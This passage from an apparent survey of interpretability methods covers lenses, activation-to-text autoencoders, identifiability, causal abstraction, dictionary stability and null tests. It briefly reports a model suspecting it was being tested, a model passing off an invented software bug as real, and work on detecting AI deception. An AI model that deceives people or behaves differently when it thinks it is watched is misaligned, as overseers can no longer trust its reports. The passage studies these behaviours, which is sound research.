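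Gurnee and colleagues found almost nothing readable in the first third of the layers, and could not tell whether the workspace starts later or the lens fails there. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* shows that the lens partly caused this result. The J-lens works backwards from the final layer, so errors can build up before it reaches the early layers. The R-lens reduces these errors by treating normalisation factors as constants and simplifying how derivatives pass through gated neurons.

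In one example, the R-lens found "Japan" at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens first found it in layer 14. At "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. In nearly all the models tested, removing R-lens directions also harmed two-step answers more than removing J-lens directions, so the R-lens's advantage went beyond tidier readouts. Readouts did not improve in the smallest models. Finding "Japan" early also does not establish that the model can already use it flexibly. The swap experiments would be needed to show that.

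Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, identify another error in the J-lens, which gives every position equal weight in its average even though some contribute very noisy derivatives. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and learns how to weight them, which mostly means discarding bad groups. It also uses the R-lens corrections and filters out spurious tokens. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens.

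A better lens has different vectors and therefore a different J-space. The figures of 10% of the variance and 25 active concepts depend on the first lens and may change with later ones. All three lenses list only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the concepts fit together.

### Turning activations into sentences

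Sentences can express such relations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of a word and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises the average of

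‖h − R(z)‖²

where R is the reconstructor. It learns from its errors directly, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for texts that allow a better reconstruction. The finished systems explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective does not reward true descriptions. The two models could develop a private code in which word choice or punctuation carries the information. The verbaliser could also copy out the original text, and the reconstructor could recompute the activation from it. Even a false statement can help the reconstructor. If the activation concerns the history of Korea's Joseon dynasty, naming a Joseon king who isn't mentioned in the text still points the reconstructor towards the right topic.

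The verbalisers' initial training also biases their descriptions. Untrained verbalisers produced nonsense, so the researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" and first trained the verbalisers on the summaries it wrote. The descriptions may sound like reports of thought partly because the summaries did.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions carried information in a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning. To check whether the descriptions were true, they had another model pick out claims about the input text and compare them with that text. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were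 more reliable. Removing true claims harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, but false claims related to the topic also helped reconstruction. Over training, reconstruction improved steadily, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat.

They also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into changes to the activation. Opus 4.6 had planned to end a couplet with "rabbit". Changing the rabbit to a mouse in the description, and the rhyme words to match, changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. This is decent evidence that the plan was real, but not that the other sentences in the description are accurate. Claims about what the model is thinking also can't be checked against any text.

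### From concepts to beliefs and desires

In the 2025 paper *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers argues that researchers should look for attitudes to whole claims, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be cooler. People mainly explain each other's behavior in these terms. His goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's relevant beliefs, desires and other attitudes.

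When Claude was told not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, the concept usually appeared in its J-space anyway. The token "damn" also appeared in the lens readout on 82% of trials, compared with 30% in the same model before its training as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition. But saying "the model regrets that it failed" adds an attitude and a claim that the readout doesn't contain. The word might be a reaction to the instruction rather than to failing. Comparing failures with successes would help to distinguish these explanations, but suppression failed on nearly every trial.

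Natural language autoencoders produce whole claims. In one safety test, the text for Opus 4.6 included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed this, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should affect such a belief. The descriptions mentioned being tested less often when prompts were more realistic, and more often when the researchers steered the model towards that idea. The researchers treat this frequency as good for comparing conditions, but not for estimating how strongly a model believes something.

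One objection to this programme is that internal evidence cannot establish what a system believes or wants without behavioural evidence. Suppose a state in an assistant is active whenever a door in a story is open. It could be the assistant's own belief, its record of what a character believes, or an assumption it is exploring for the user. The state carries the same information in each case, but the assistant uses it differently, for example in whether it asserts that the door is open when speaking for itself. Behaviour alone is not enough either, because an assistant might tell the truth out of honesty or because it believes someone is watching. Chalmers's proposal covers both behaviour and mechanisms, so the objection applies mainly to inferring attitudes from activations alone.

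Deception combines several attitudes. A deceiver takes something to be false and intends someone else to believe it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Lewis Smith and colleagues warn against expecting deception to have one simple internal correlate. They add that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, which they need to test a detector. In the J-lens results, "fake" appeared when Opus 4.5 read search results that an auditor had fabricated, and also when Opus 4.6 set out to pass off an invented software bug as real. A detector that looked for "fake" would flag models that notice a fraud as well as models that commit one.

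## How to check whether a different description fits equally well

Most of the evidence for a workspace in Claude fitted a plain shared store equally well. This is common, because other descriptions that nobody has tried may pass the same tests. A description is identifiable if it is the only one that passes, ignoring differences that everyone accepts as trivial, such as the order in which a dictionary lists its latents. Identifiability depends on the tests, since fewer descriptions pass stricter ones.

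To check it, a researcher keeps the tests fixed and looks for a rival:

1. Write down the criteria that the description had to pass, with their thresholds.
2. State which differences between descriptions count as trivial.
3. Search for a different description that passes, with as much effort as went into finding the original.
4. If there is one, look for an input or intervention on which the two disagree, and run it.
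5. If there is no such experiment, claim only what the two descriptions share.

Researchers have to set the criteria before they consider rival descriptions, because it is tempting to make the criteria stricter once an unwelcome rival appears. They can still add a test later, but the original description must pass it too.

### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

The exclusive-or of a and b is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm computes it as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), and another as (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a). Each has two intermediate values.

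| a, b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The algorithms agree on every output, so testing outputs can't distinguish them, but an intervention sometimes can. If two researchers disagree about whether location L in a network holds (a OR b) or (a AND NOT b), they can run the network on (0, 0), replace the activation at L with the one from another input, and read the output.

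| Input copied from | Answer if L holds a OR b | Answer if L holds a AND NOT b |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

Copying only from (1, 0) gives a result that fits every candidate algorithm, so researchers could read it as support for whichever one they already favoured. Copying from either of the other inputs distinguishes the algorithms, but only at location L. A rival algorithm's variables may correspond to other neurons, where testing it requires different swaps.

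### Counting rivals in small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to try a very large number of explanations. Their main example is a network that computes exclusive-or with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They searched it in the two ways researchers search larger models: finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and choosing an algorithm and then looking for where the network implements it.

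| What they searched for | What counted as passing | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Right on every test input with the rest of the network removed | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits | Every neuron's activations match a logic gate fed by earlier neurons | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Algorithms | Perfect interchange intervention accuracy at some location | Both of the two they tried |
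| Locations for those algorithms | The same | 159 |

The two algorithms were the ones in the example above. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes more generally that there can be several valid alignments even between a fixed network and a fixed algorithm.

The circuit counts are less alarming than they look, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by one connection that hardly matters, and the circuit searches didn't swap any intermediate values. The 159 locations are harder to dismiss, because they passed every swap and belong to two different procedures. Still, exclusive-or has only four inputs, so there are only 16 pairs of inputs for a swap, apart from the random noise that the researchers added. A richer task would give a wrong description more chances to fail. The number of rivals did fall when Méloux and colleagues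 trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, although there was no noticeable further drop beyond four gates.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid location for one algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

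Nobody can repeat this search on a language model, because there are too many circuits to list. In a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed. Shi and colleagues could drop many edges from the IOI circuit, which also suggests that circuits in language models have alternatives that fit nearly as well. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models might behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

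### When the mapping does the work

A causal abstraction needs a mapping between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if this mapping can be any invertible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

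- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The layers have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each.
- The network solves the task.

Exclusive-or shows how this can happen. If the four inputs produce four different activations at some layer, we can describe each activation by two new coordinates, the value of a OR b and a tag that identifies the input. Copying the value from (0, 1) into the run on (0, 0) gives "1, tag 00", a combination that no input produces. The mapping can therefore translate it back into any unused activation, including one that makes the network output 1, as the algorithm predicts. The mapping is then a lookup table containing the algorithm's outputs, and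 the same method works for a AND NOT b or any other variable.

The theorem does not cover untrained networks, because they do not solve the task, so Sutter and colleagues tested them experimentally. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a version of the IOI task. The algorithm they tested has one variable, which records whether two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and so determines which name comes next. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, models with random weights reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. A random model has not learned this algorithm, so the mapping must have supplied it.

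The mapping kept its high score on new sentences, but failed when those sentences used names absent from its training data. This is compatible with the theorem, which guarantees that a perfect mapping exists but not that one can learn it from limited data. Training the mapping on one set of names and scoring it on another is therefore an easy test to run.

### What justifies a limit on the mapping?

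A test that every network passes gives no evidence about any particular network. Limiting the mapping to simple functions makes the test informative because simple mappings can fail. Suppose a layer only holds a and b as its two coordinates, before the network has computed anything. The lookup table still finds a OR b there, but a rotation that looks for it along the diagonal direction (1, 1) does not. Copying the coordinate along that diagonal from the run on input (1, 1) into the run on input (0, 0) produces exactly the activation for input (1, 1), so the network answers 0 where the algorithm predicts 1.

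In the Pythia experiments, linear mappings were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot turn it into a formal argument for linear mappings. They recommend choosing the kind of mapping case by case.

Using the linear representation hypothesis to justify considering only linear mappings is circular if the aim is to test that hypothesis. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that no one had yet found a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly. This supports the hypothesis less than it seems to, since researchers who use only linear mappings are unlikely to find such a model. The paper reports that neuroscientists also favour linear mappings but disagree about whether these mappings are too permissive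 or too strict.

A better justification is that attention heads and MLP neurons begin by multiplying the residual stream by weights, so a linear mapping finds roughly what the next component could read in one step. This argument still holds when a variable doesn't lie along a single line, because a swap can replace a whole plane or a six-dimensional subspace, including any curve inside it, such as the one that represents the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

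Even a linear mapping can create a connection that the network lacks. Suppose the value along one direction, g, is −1 for sentences about a man and 1 for sentences about a woman. The value along another direction, s, makes the next verb singular when negative and plural when positive. Both "The man" and "The woman" have s = −1. A researcher chooses the coordinates u = g and v = s − g, so "The man" has u = −1 and v = 0. If the researcher copies u = 1 from "The woman" into "The man" and keeps v = 0, then s = u + v = 1 and the verb becomes plural. The model appears to make verbs plural after women, but only because changing u with v fixed changes s as well as g.

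Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, produced this effect in Pythia 1B with a rotation followed by a linear change to two coordinates. They then used the same kind of mapping on the carry in two-digit addition, which rotations had failed to locate properly in Llama 3.1 8B. The new mapping could control the carry, but removing its two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%. Other components may have compensated for the removal. But the researchers could also use the carry signal to shift the answer by amounts other than 10. A real carry only changes the answer by 10, so the signal's link to the carry was probably spurious.

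Another check is to compare the direction that separates a variable's values with the direction that changes the model's output. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, Sutter and colleagues found that the direction separating singular from plural subjects could line up with the direction that changed the verb. In both spurious cases, the two directions were at right angles. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes further safeguards, such as giving each variable a separate part of the network and changing several variables at once, but notes that a sufficiently contrived mapping can still pass.

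### Do dictionaries agree with one another?

Researchers can easily produce a rival to a sparse autoencoder's description by training a second autoencoder on the same data, starting from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this and paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

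Two separately trained dictionaries of about 32,000 latents shared 42% of their latents on Pythia 160M. On Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents shared 30%. Comparing more dictionaries reduced the unmatched share only slowly. With nine for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these had good descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A readable label therefore doesn't mean that another training run would find the same latent.

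The overlap was higher for SAEs with the original sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, and it rose with longer training. It fell as dictionaries grew, whereas one would expect it to rise if larger dictionaries were converging on a true list.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the disagreement affects reconstruction less than these percentages suggest. Latents that reappear across training runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. Some of them seem to divide the same low-dimensional subspace in different ways, just as you can draw different axes on the same plane, in which case only the subspace is identifiable, not the individual latents.

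In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of different sizes. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit splits into smaller ones. To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger GPT-2 dictionary into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller dictionary had been missing something. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for "make sure" that had no counterpart in a dictionary of 768. Some of this difference could come from the random starting weights instead of the size. Repeating the test with two dictionaries of equal size but different starting weights would show how much.

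To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The second SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four to represent each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of such entries, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

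This is good evidence that many latents are partly composites, as in the earlier example of one latent for each coloured shape. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% may include whatever is specific to Einstein, so the experiment does not show that the latent consists only of those parts.

The results are also hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' finding that most directions in a dictionary for embedding models recurred in every larger one. Dictionaries may share a core set of directions while the rest change with dictionary size and random seed. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that any current dictionary is the model's own list of features, but not the idea that such a list exists.

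### What the data must contain

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that studies when researchers can recover hidden variables from data. Its basic result is that many sets of variables explain the same observations equally well unless researchers make further assumptions or have a special kind of data. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should therefore state which assumptions they rely on.

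One remedy is to use data in which the variables change separately. Sparse shift autoencoders learn from pairs of texts that differ in a few unknown concepts. Under the method's assumptions, they provably recover the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together, however, the method recovers a mixture of the two. This would happen if every positive review in a dataset were about a film and every negative one about a restaurant. To find a direction for sentiment, a researcher would need pairs of reviews that differ in sentiment but share a topic.

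Sparsity can also supply the missing assumption. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves a result for networks trained to classify, in which a matrix A turns a list of hidden variables z into the part of the activation that the classifier uses. If at most k variables are active at once, z is the only solution that is this sparse, provided that

spark(A) > 2k

where the spark is the smallest number of columns of A that are linearly dependent. The reason is that if two different lists gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2k columns that adds up to zero. The condition rules this out.

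The three vectors at 120 degrees have a spark of 3, so the guarantee covers only one active feature at a time. Requiring nonnegative values, as most SAEs do, can extend it to more active features. The theorem also assumes A is known and only z has to be recovered, while an SAE has to learn its dictionary as well.

### Living with rivals

One response is to require agreement between training runs and to train for it. Nelson and colleagues call such agreement a bare minimum, because two conflicting accounts of the true mechanism cannot both be right. They made three successive changes to a TopK SAE, then measured how much the latents activated in two training runs overlapped, with 1 meaning complete agreement.

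| Version | Artificial data | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Negative activations allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Also penalises overlap between latents | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Also uses a five-step encoder | 1.00 | 0.38 |

The full method solved the problem on artificial data with randomly chosen directions. On the language model, it gave the best reconstructions but the worst agreement, which Nelson and colleagues attribute to training difficulties. Allowing negative activations helped most on the language model.

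Agreement between runs removes one reason to doubt a latent, but it doesn't prove the latent is correct. The usual sparsity penalty rewards absorption regardless of the starting weights, so every run may learn the same misleading latent.

Another response is to accept different descriptions for different purposes. Leask and colleagues advise trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Physicists likewise use the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. This approach does not help with the exclusive-or network, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. Those explanations conflict, because if location L holds a OR b, it does not also hold a AND NOT b.

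The most practical response is to require only that the descriptions that fit agree on the prediction that matters. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, a quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every description that fits, even if the full description is not identifiable. Both exclusive-or algorithms predict an answer of 1 when a researcher copies L from (1, 0) into (0, 0), so a researcher who needs only that prediction does not have to choose between them. An auditor may want to know whether disabling one attention head will stop a behaviour. If every circuit that passes the tests predicts that it will, the auditor can ignore the other differences between the circuits. The auditor can never list every rival circuit, so they should look mainly for ones that predict the opposite.

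## How to check whether a method finds structure that is not there

A method can return a convincing description of structure that a network does not have. For example, flexible causal-abstraction mappings located an algorithm for a naming task in Pythia models with random weights. To catch such cases, researchers use a null test, in which they run the same method with the same settings on a system that lacks the claimed structure. They then count as evidence only the amount by which the original result exceeds the null result. Suppose a probe reads sentiment with 80% accuracy from a trained model and 75% from a model with random weights, while guessing gives 50%. Only 5 of the 30 points above guessing are then evidence that the trained model learned to represent sentiment.

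### Choosing the baseline

Each null removes one kind of structure and keeps others, so beating it supports only a specific conclusion.

| Null | What it keeps | What a clearly better result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the method | The method is fitting noise |
| Random directions | The trained network's activations | Any direction would do as well |
| Randomly rotated activations | All lengths and angles | The neurons' axes are no better than any others |
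| Random layers, trained token vectors | The text, the architecture and the vocabulary | The token vectors already contained the result |
| All weights random | The text and the architecture | The result needs no training |
| Noise in place of each token's vector | The trained weights | The method finds patterns in anything |

The forum post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* ran one automated labelling procedure on learned dictionaries, neurons and random directions, scoring 40 to 150 units of each kind. The learned dictionaries scored highest, so not every direction in a trained network is equally easy to label. This comparison can't show whether the labels describe anything the network learned, because that would require comparing the results with those from a network that has learned nothing.

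### Dictionaries for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights of the same mean and variance. A language model wrote a label for each latent from the passages that activated it most. It then used the label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were tokens that activated the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

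Across 100 latents per layer, the trained and random networks had similar scores, while a control that replaced the token vectors with noise scored at about chance. The table shows average scores for the 16 randomly chosen latents that the paper prints for each version of the largest model. It also shows token entropy, which is 0 if a latent responds to only one token and rises as its activation spreads over more tokens.

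| Version of the model | Label score, layers 0–12 | Label score, layers 16–28 | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random layers, trained token vectors | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| All weights random | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Trained, with noise for token vectors | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Each figure is based on only eight latents, so small differences are weak evidence. But in the later layers, where one would expect the most abstract features, the random networks scored higher than the trained one. The random networks' latents mostly respond to one or two tokens, which makes them easy to label. One latent in a fully random network responded only to the word "vegetables" and scored 0.96.

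Entropy alone does not identify a trained network either, because the noise control has the same entropy in the later layers. Only the trained model had latents that both respond to many different tokens and match their labels.

### Structure that comes from the text

One reply is that a random network is not empty, because the structure of the text passes through it. Suppose the token vectors are sparse sums of features, x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z lists the few active features. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives

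Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same features are active on the same tokens, so a sparse autoencoder can still find them. Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data through a small random MLP, which is nonlinear. The outputs still looked sparse, and the network may have added sparsity. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect explains their results on language models.

This reply is correct. The "vegetables" latent describes something real, but a random network contains it too, so its high score is not evidence of learning. Heap and colleagues conclude only that average label scores cannot show whether dictionaries for trained models contain anything more than dictionaries for random networks do.

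Training the dictionary again from different starting weights is another way to tell latents from a trained model apart from those of a random one. Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents from a random GPT-2 also got high label scores, but did not reappear after retraining. Many latents from trained models do not reappear either, so this test works better for a whole dictionary than for a single latent.

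Latents that depend on a few tokens are also a problem in trained models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that 30% to 78% of the highest-ranked candidates for "reasoning" latents got most of their activation from a small set of tokens, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Such a latent might respond to a word like "therefore" whether or not the text contains reasoning.

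### How a vague label can score well

Automated labelling is now cheap enough to run on whole dictionaries. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Labels are commonly scored in three ways. In simulation, a model uses the label to guess the activation at each token, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. In detection, the model guesses which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, which Heap and colleagues used, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the latent.

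As with Goodfire's neuron descriptions, detection usually compares activating passages with random ones, which inflates the scores of vague labels. Suppose a latent responds only to house numbers, which occur in one passage in 1,000, and its label is "numbers", which occur in 10% of passages. In a test with 50 passages of each kind, the label is right about all 50 activating passages and about 45 random ones, so it scores 95%. But in 1,000 ordinary passages, it would predict activity in about 100 and be right about only one of them. If the random passages were replaced with ones containing dates, prices or phone numbers, the score would fall to about 50%.

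Fuzzing doesn't fully solve the problem. One latent in the trained Pythia model had the label "numbers often used as identifiers, counters, or other reference values" and scored 0.96, although its printed examples are mostly house numbers in European addresses. In a fully random network, a latent labelled as polite expressions of gratitude scored 0.95. Its five printed examples share only the letters "cou", as in "couple" and the French "découvrir". The latent may also respond to thanks in other passages, but the score alone would not show that the label leaves out "cou".

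### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data to show that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true features. They also built random baselines for real models by training dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B with part of each dictionary kept at or near random values. One version fixed the latents' directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the directions move, but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or higher.

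The soft-frozen dictionaries did nearly as well as fully trained ones. They explained 79% of the variance compared with 85%, and their labels were 88% accurate compared with 90%. They matched the fully trained ones on an editing test, which swaps latents to change a model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak there.

The soft-frozen version is a weak null, however, because training can still change its directions a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any chosen feature at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, the dictionary explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for full training,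 so those two measures do detect learning.

Another common measure scores a dictionary by how well its single best latent predicts a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. This measure failed to distinguish trained dictionaries even from those with fixed random directions. At one sparsity setting, both scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance.

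### Ten thousand tests at once

Neuroscientists know this problem from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran a standard analysis. Activity in parts of the salmon's brain appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

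Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 neurons or latents for a link to sentiment and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. If none of them has such a link, about 500 will still pass and get a false label.

Now suppose that 200 units do track sentiment, and that the test detects 80% of them. It labels those 160 units correctly, but it also labels 5% of the other 9,800, or 490, so three quarters of the labels are false. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, to 0.000005, keeps the chance of even one false label below 5%, but misses more of the units that track sentiment weakly. The researcher could instead test the 650 labeled units again on new data. If the errors in the two tests are independent, about 128 correct labels and 25 false ones remain, so the share of false labels falls from 75% to 16%.

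Correcting for the number of tests deals only with chance findings. A random network's activations can still have a real, repeatable link to sentiment, because words like "terrible" have their own vectors.

### Testing against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing a result with those from many randomised networks. If a researcher runs the method on B of them, the p-value is

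p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is low enough for a single test at the 5% level. Testing 10,000 units separately would take about 200,000 random networks to reach the corrected threshold, so this test suits a method's overall score better than the label of each unit.

The paper applied the test to three probing experiments, with 100 random networks in each.

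| Property | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer clearly beat guessing, but none significantly beat the random networks |
| Part of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers beat the random networks |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia 160M, with the trained token vectors kept in the random versions | The final layers clearly beat the random networks |

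BERT may still have a learned representation of sentiment. Its later layers showed a growing advantage over the random networks, and a larger sample might make that advantage significant. In the geography experiment, the token vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers lowered that figure to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers therefore add a little to the geographic information already in the token vectors, but comparing the model with guessing would have made their contribution look much larger.

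### Explanations as statistical estimates

The paper's larger proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate, which a method infers from limited data and which can be wrong or uncertain. The researcher first states which questions the explanation must answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure an error. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)

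where D measures the difference between two answers. Circuit faithfulness fits this scheme, with subsets of the components as the allowed explanations. So does interchange intervention accuracy, which equals one minus the average error over swaps.

This separates problems that a single score combines. If even the best allowed explanation has a large error, the vocabulary is inadequate. One could test the linear representation hypothesis this way, by measuring the error of the best linear description. If several explanations have equally low errors, the researcher should report them all, not just the one the method returned. If the result changes with the random seed or the sample of prompts, the researcher should report the range.

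Under the proposal, researchers can still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation, as long as they disclose the choice. The proposal also does not apply to exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. Its reporting rules are worth following even without the formal framework, since some nulls are very easy to run. For example, rotating the activations of one layer requires no retraining.

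### A unit whose meaning changes with the dataset

A unit can pass a test against chance and still have the wrong label. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) examined the sentences that most activated individual neurons. Within one dataset, a neuron's top sentences often seemed to share a simple theme, but its top sentences in another dataset could suggest a different one. The same was true of combinations of neurons.

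"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" attributes the illusion that a neuron represents a single theme partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one dataset. Similar sentences lie close together in activation space, so the few sentences furthest along almost any direction may come from the same cluster. In a collection of film reviews they might all complain about length, and in an encyclopedia they might all describe geological periods. The neuron may represent neither theme. To check a neuron's label, researchers should repeat the search on a different kind of text, look at weaker activations as well as the strongest, and see whether random directions produce equally clear themes.

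### A patch that works through a dormant pathway

Interventions can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how patching illusions arise. For example, a layer might store three numbers for an input x: a = x, b = 0 and c = x. The next layer computes 2b + c. Since b is 0, the model outputs x using only c.

A researcher suspects that x lies along the direction (1, 1) in the plane of a and b. The researcher copies the component along that direction from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

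| Run | a | b | c | Output, 2b + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| x = 1 after patching | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The patched model gives exactly the predicted answer, but c, the only number that normally carries x to the output, has not changed. The number a varies with x but does not affect the output. The number b could affect the output, but it is always zero without the patch. The patch changes a and b together, so b now carries x to the output. Copying either number alone leaves the output at 1.

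Makelov and colleagues recommend removing the part of a direction that does not affect later components and patching only the rest. If the effect disappears, they call the original effect an illusion. They found such illusions in the indirect object identification task and in factual recall.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reply that this definition also rejects explanations most researchers would accept, and that the practical cases result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. If they are right, failing the test is a warning but doesn't prove an explanation wrong. The three-number example still shows that a successful patch doesn't prove the model normally uses the patched direction. Researchers can also check whether the patched activations ever occur on real inputs. In the example they don't, because b is never 2.

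### A chip with a known design

Testing a method on a system whose workings are known can expose a false interpretation of a real effect, which a null test cannot do. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. They treated three video games, including Donkey Kong, as the chip's "behaviours".

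Jonas and Kording removed a simulated microprocessor's transistors one at a time and checked which games still started. Removing any one of certain transistors stopped only Donkey Kong, so someone who did not know the chip's design might call these "Donkey Kong transistors". The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the screen, much as neurons in the visual system respond to light. But engineers know that each transistor is a simple switch in circuits for general operations such as addition. No part of the chip is dedicated to Donkey Kong, which depends on some operations that the other games do not use.

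These findings would pass the usual null tests because the effects are real and repeatable. The mistake is to conclude that a transistor's function is to run a particular game because the game needs it. A researcher who ablates an attention head and tests only a few tasks can make the same mistake.

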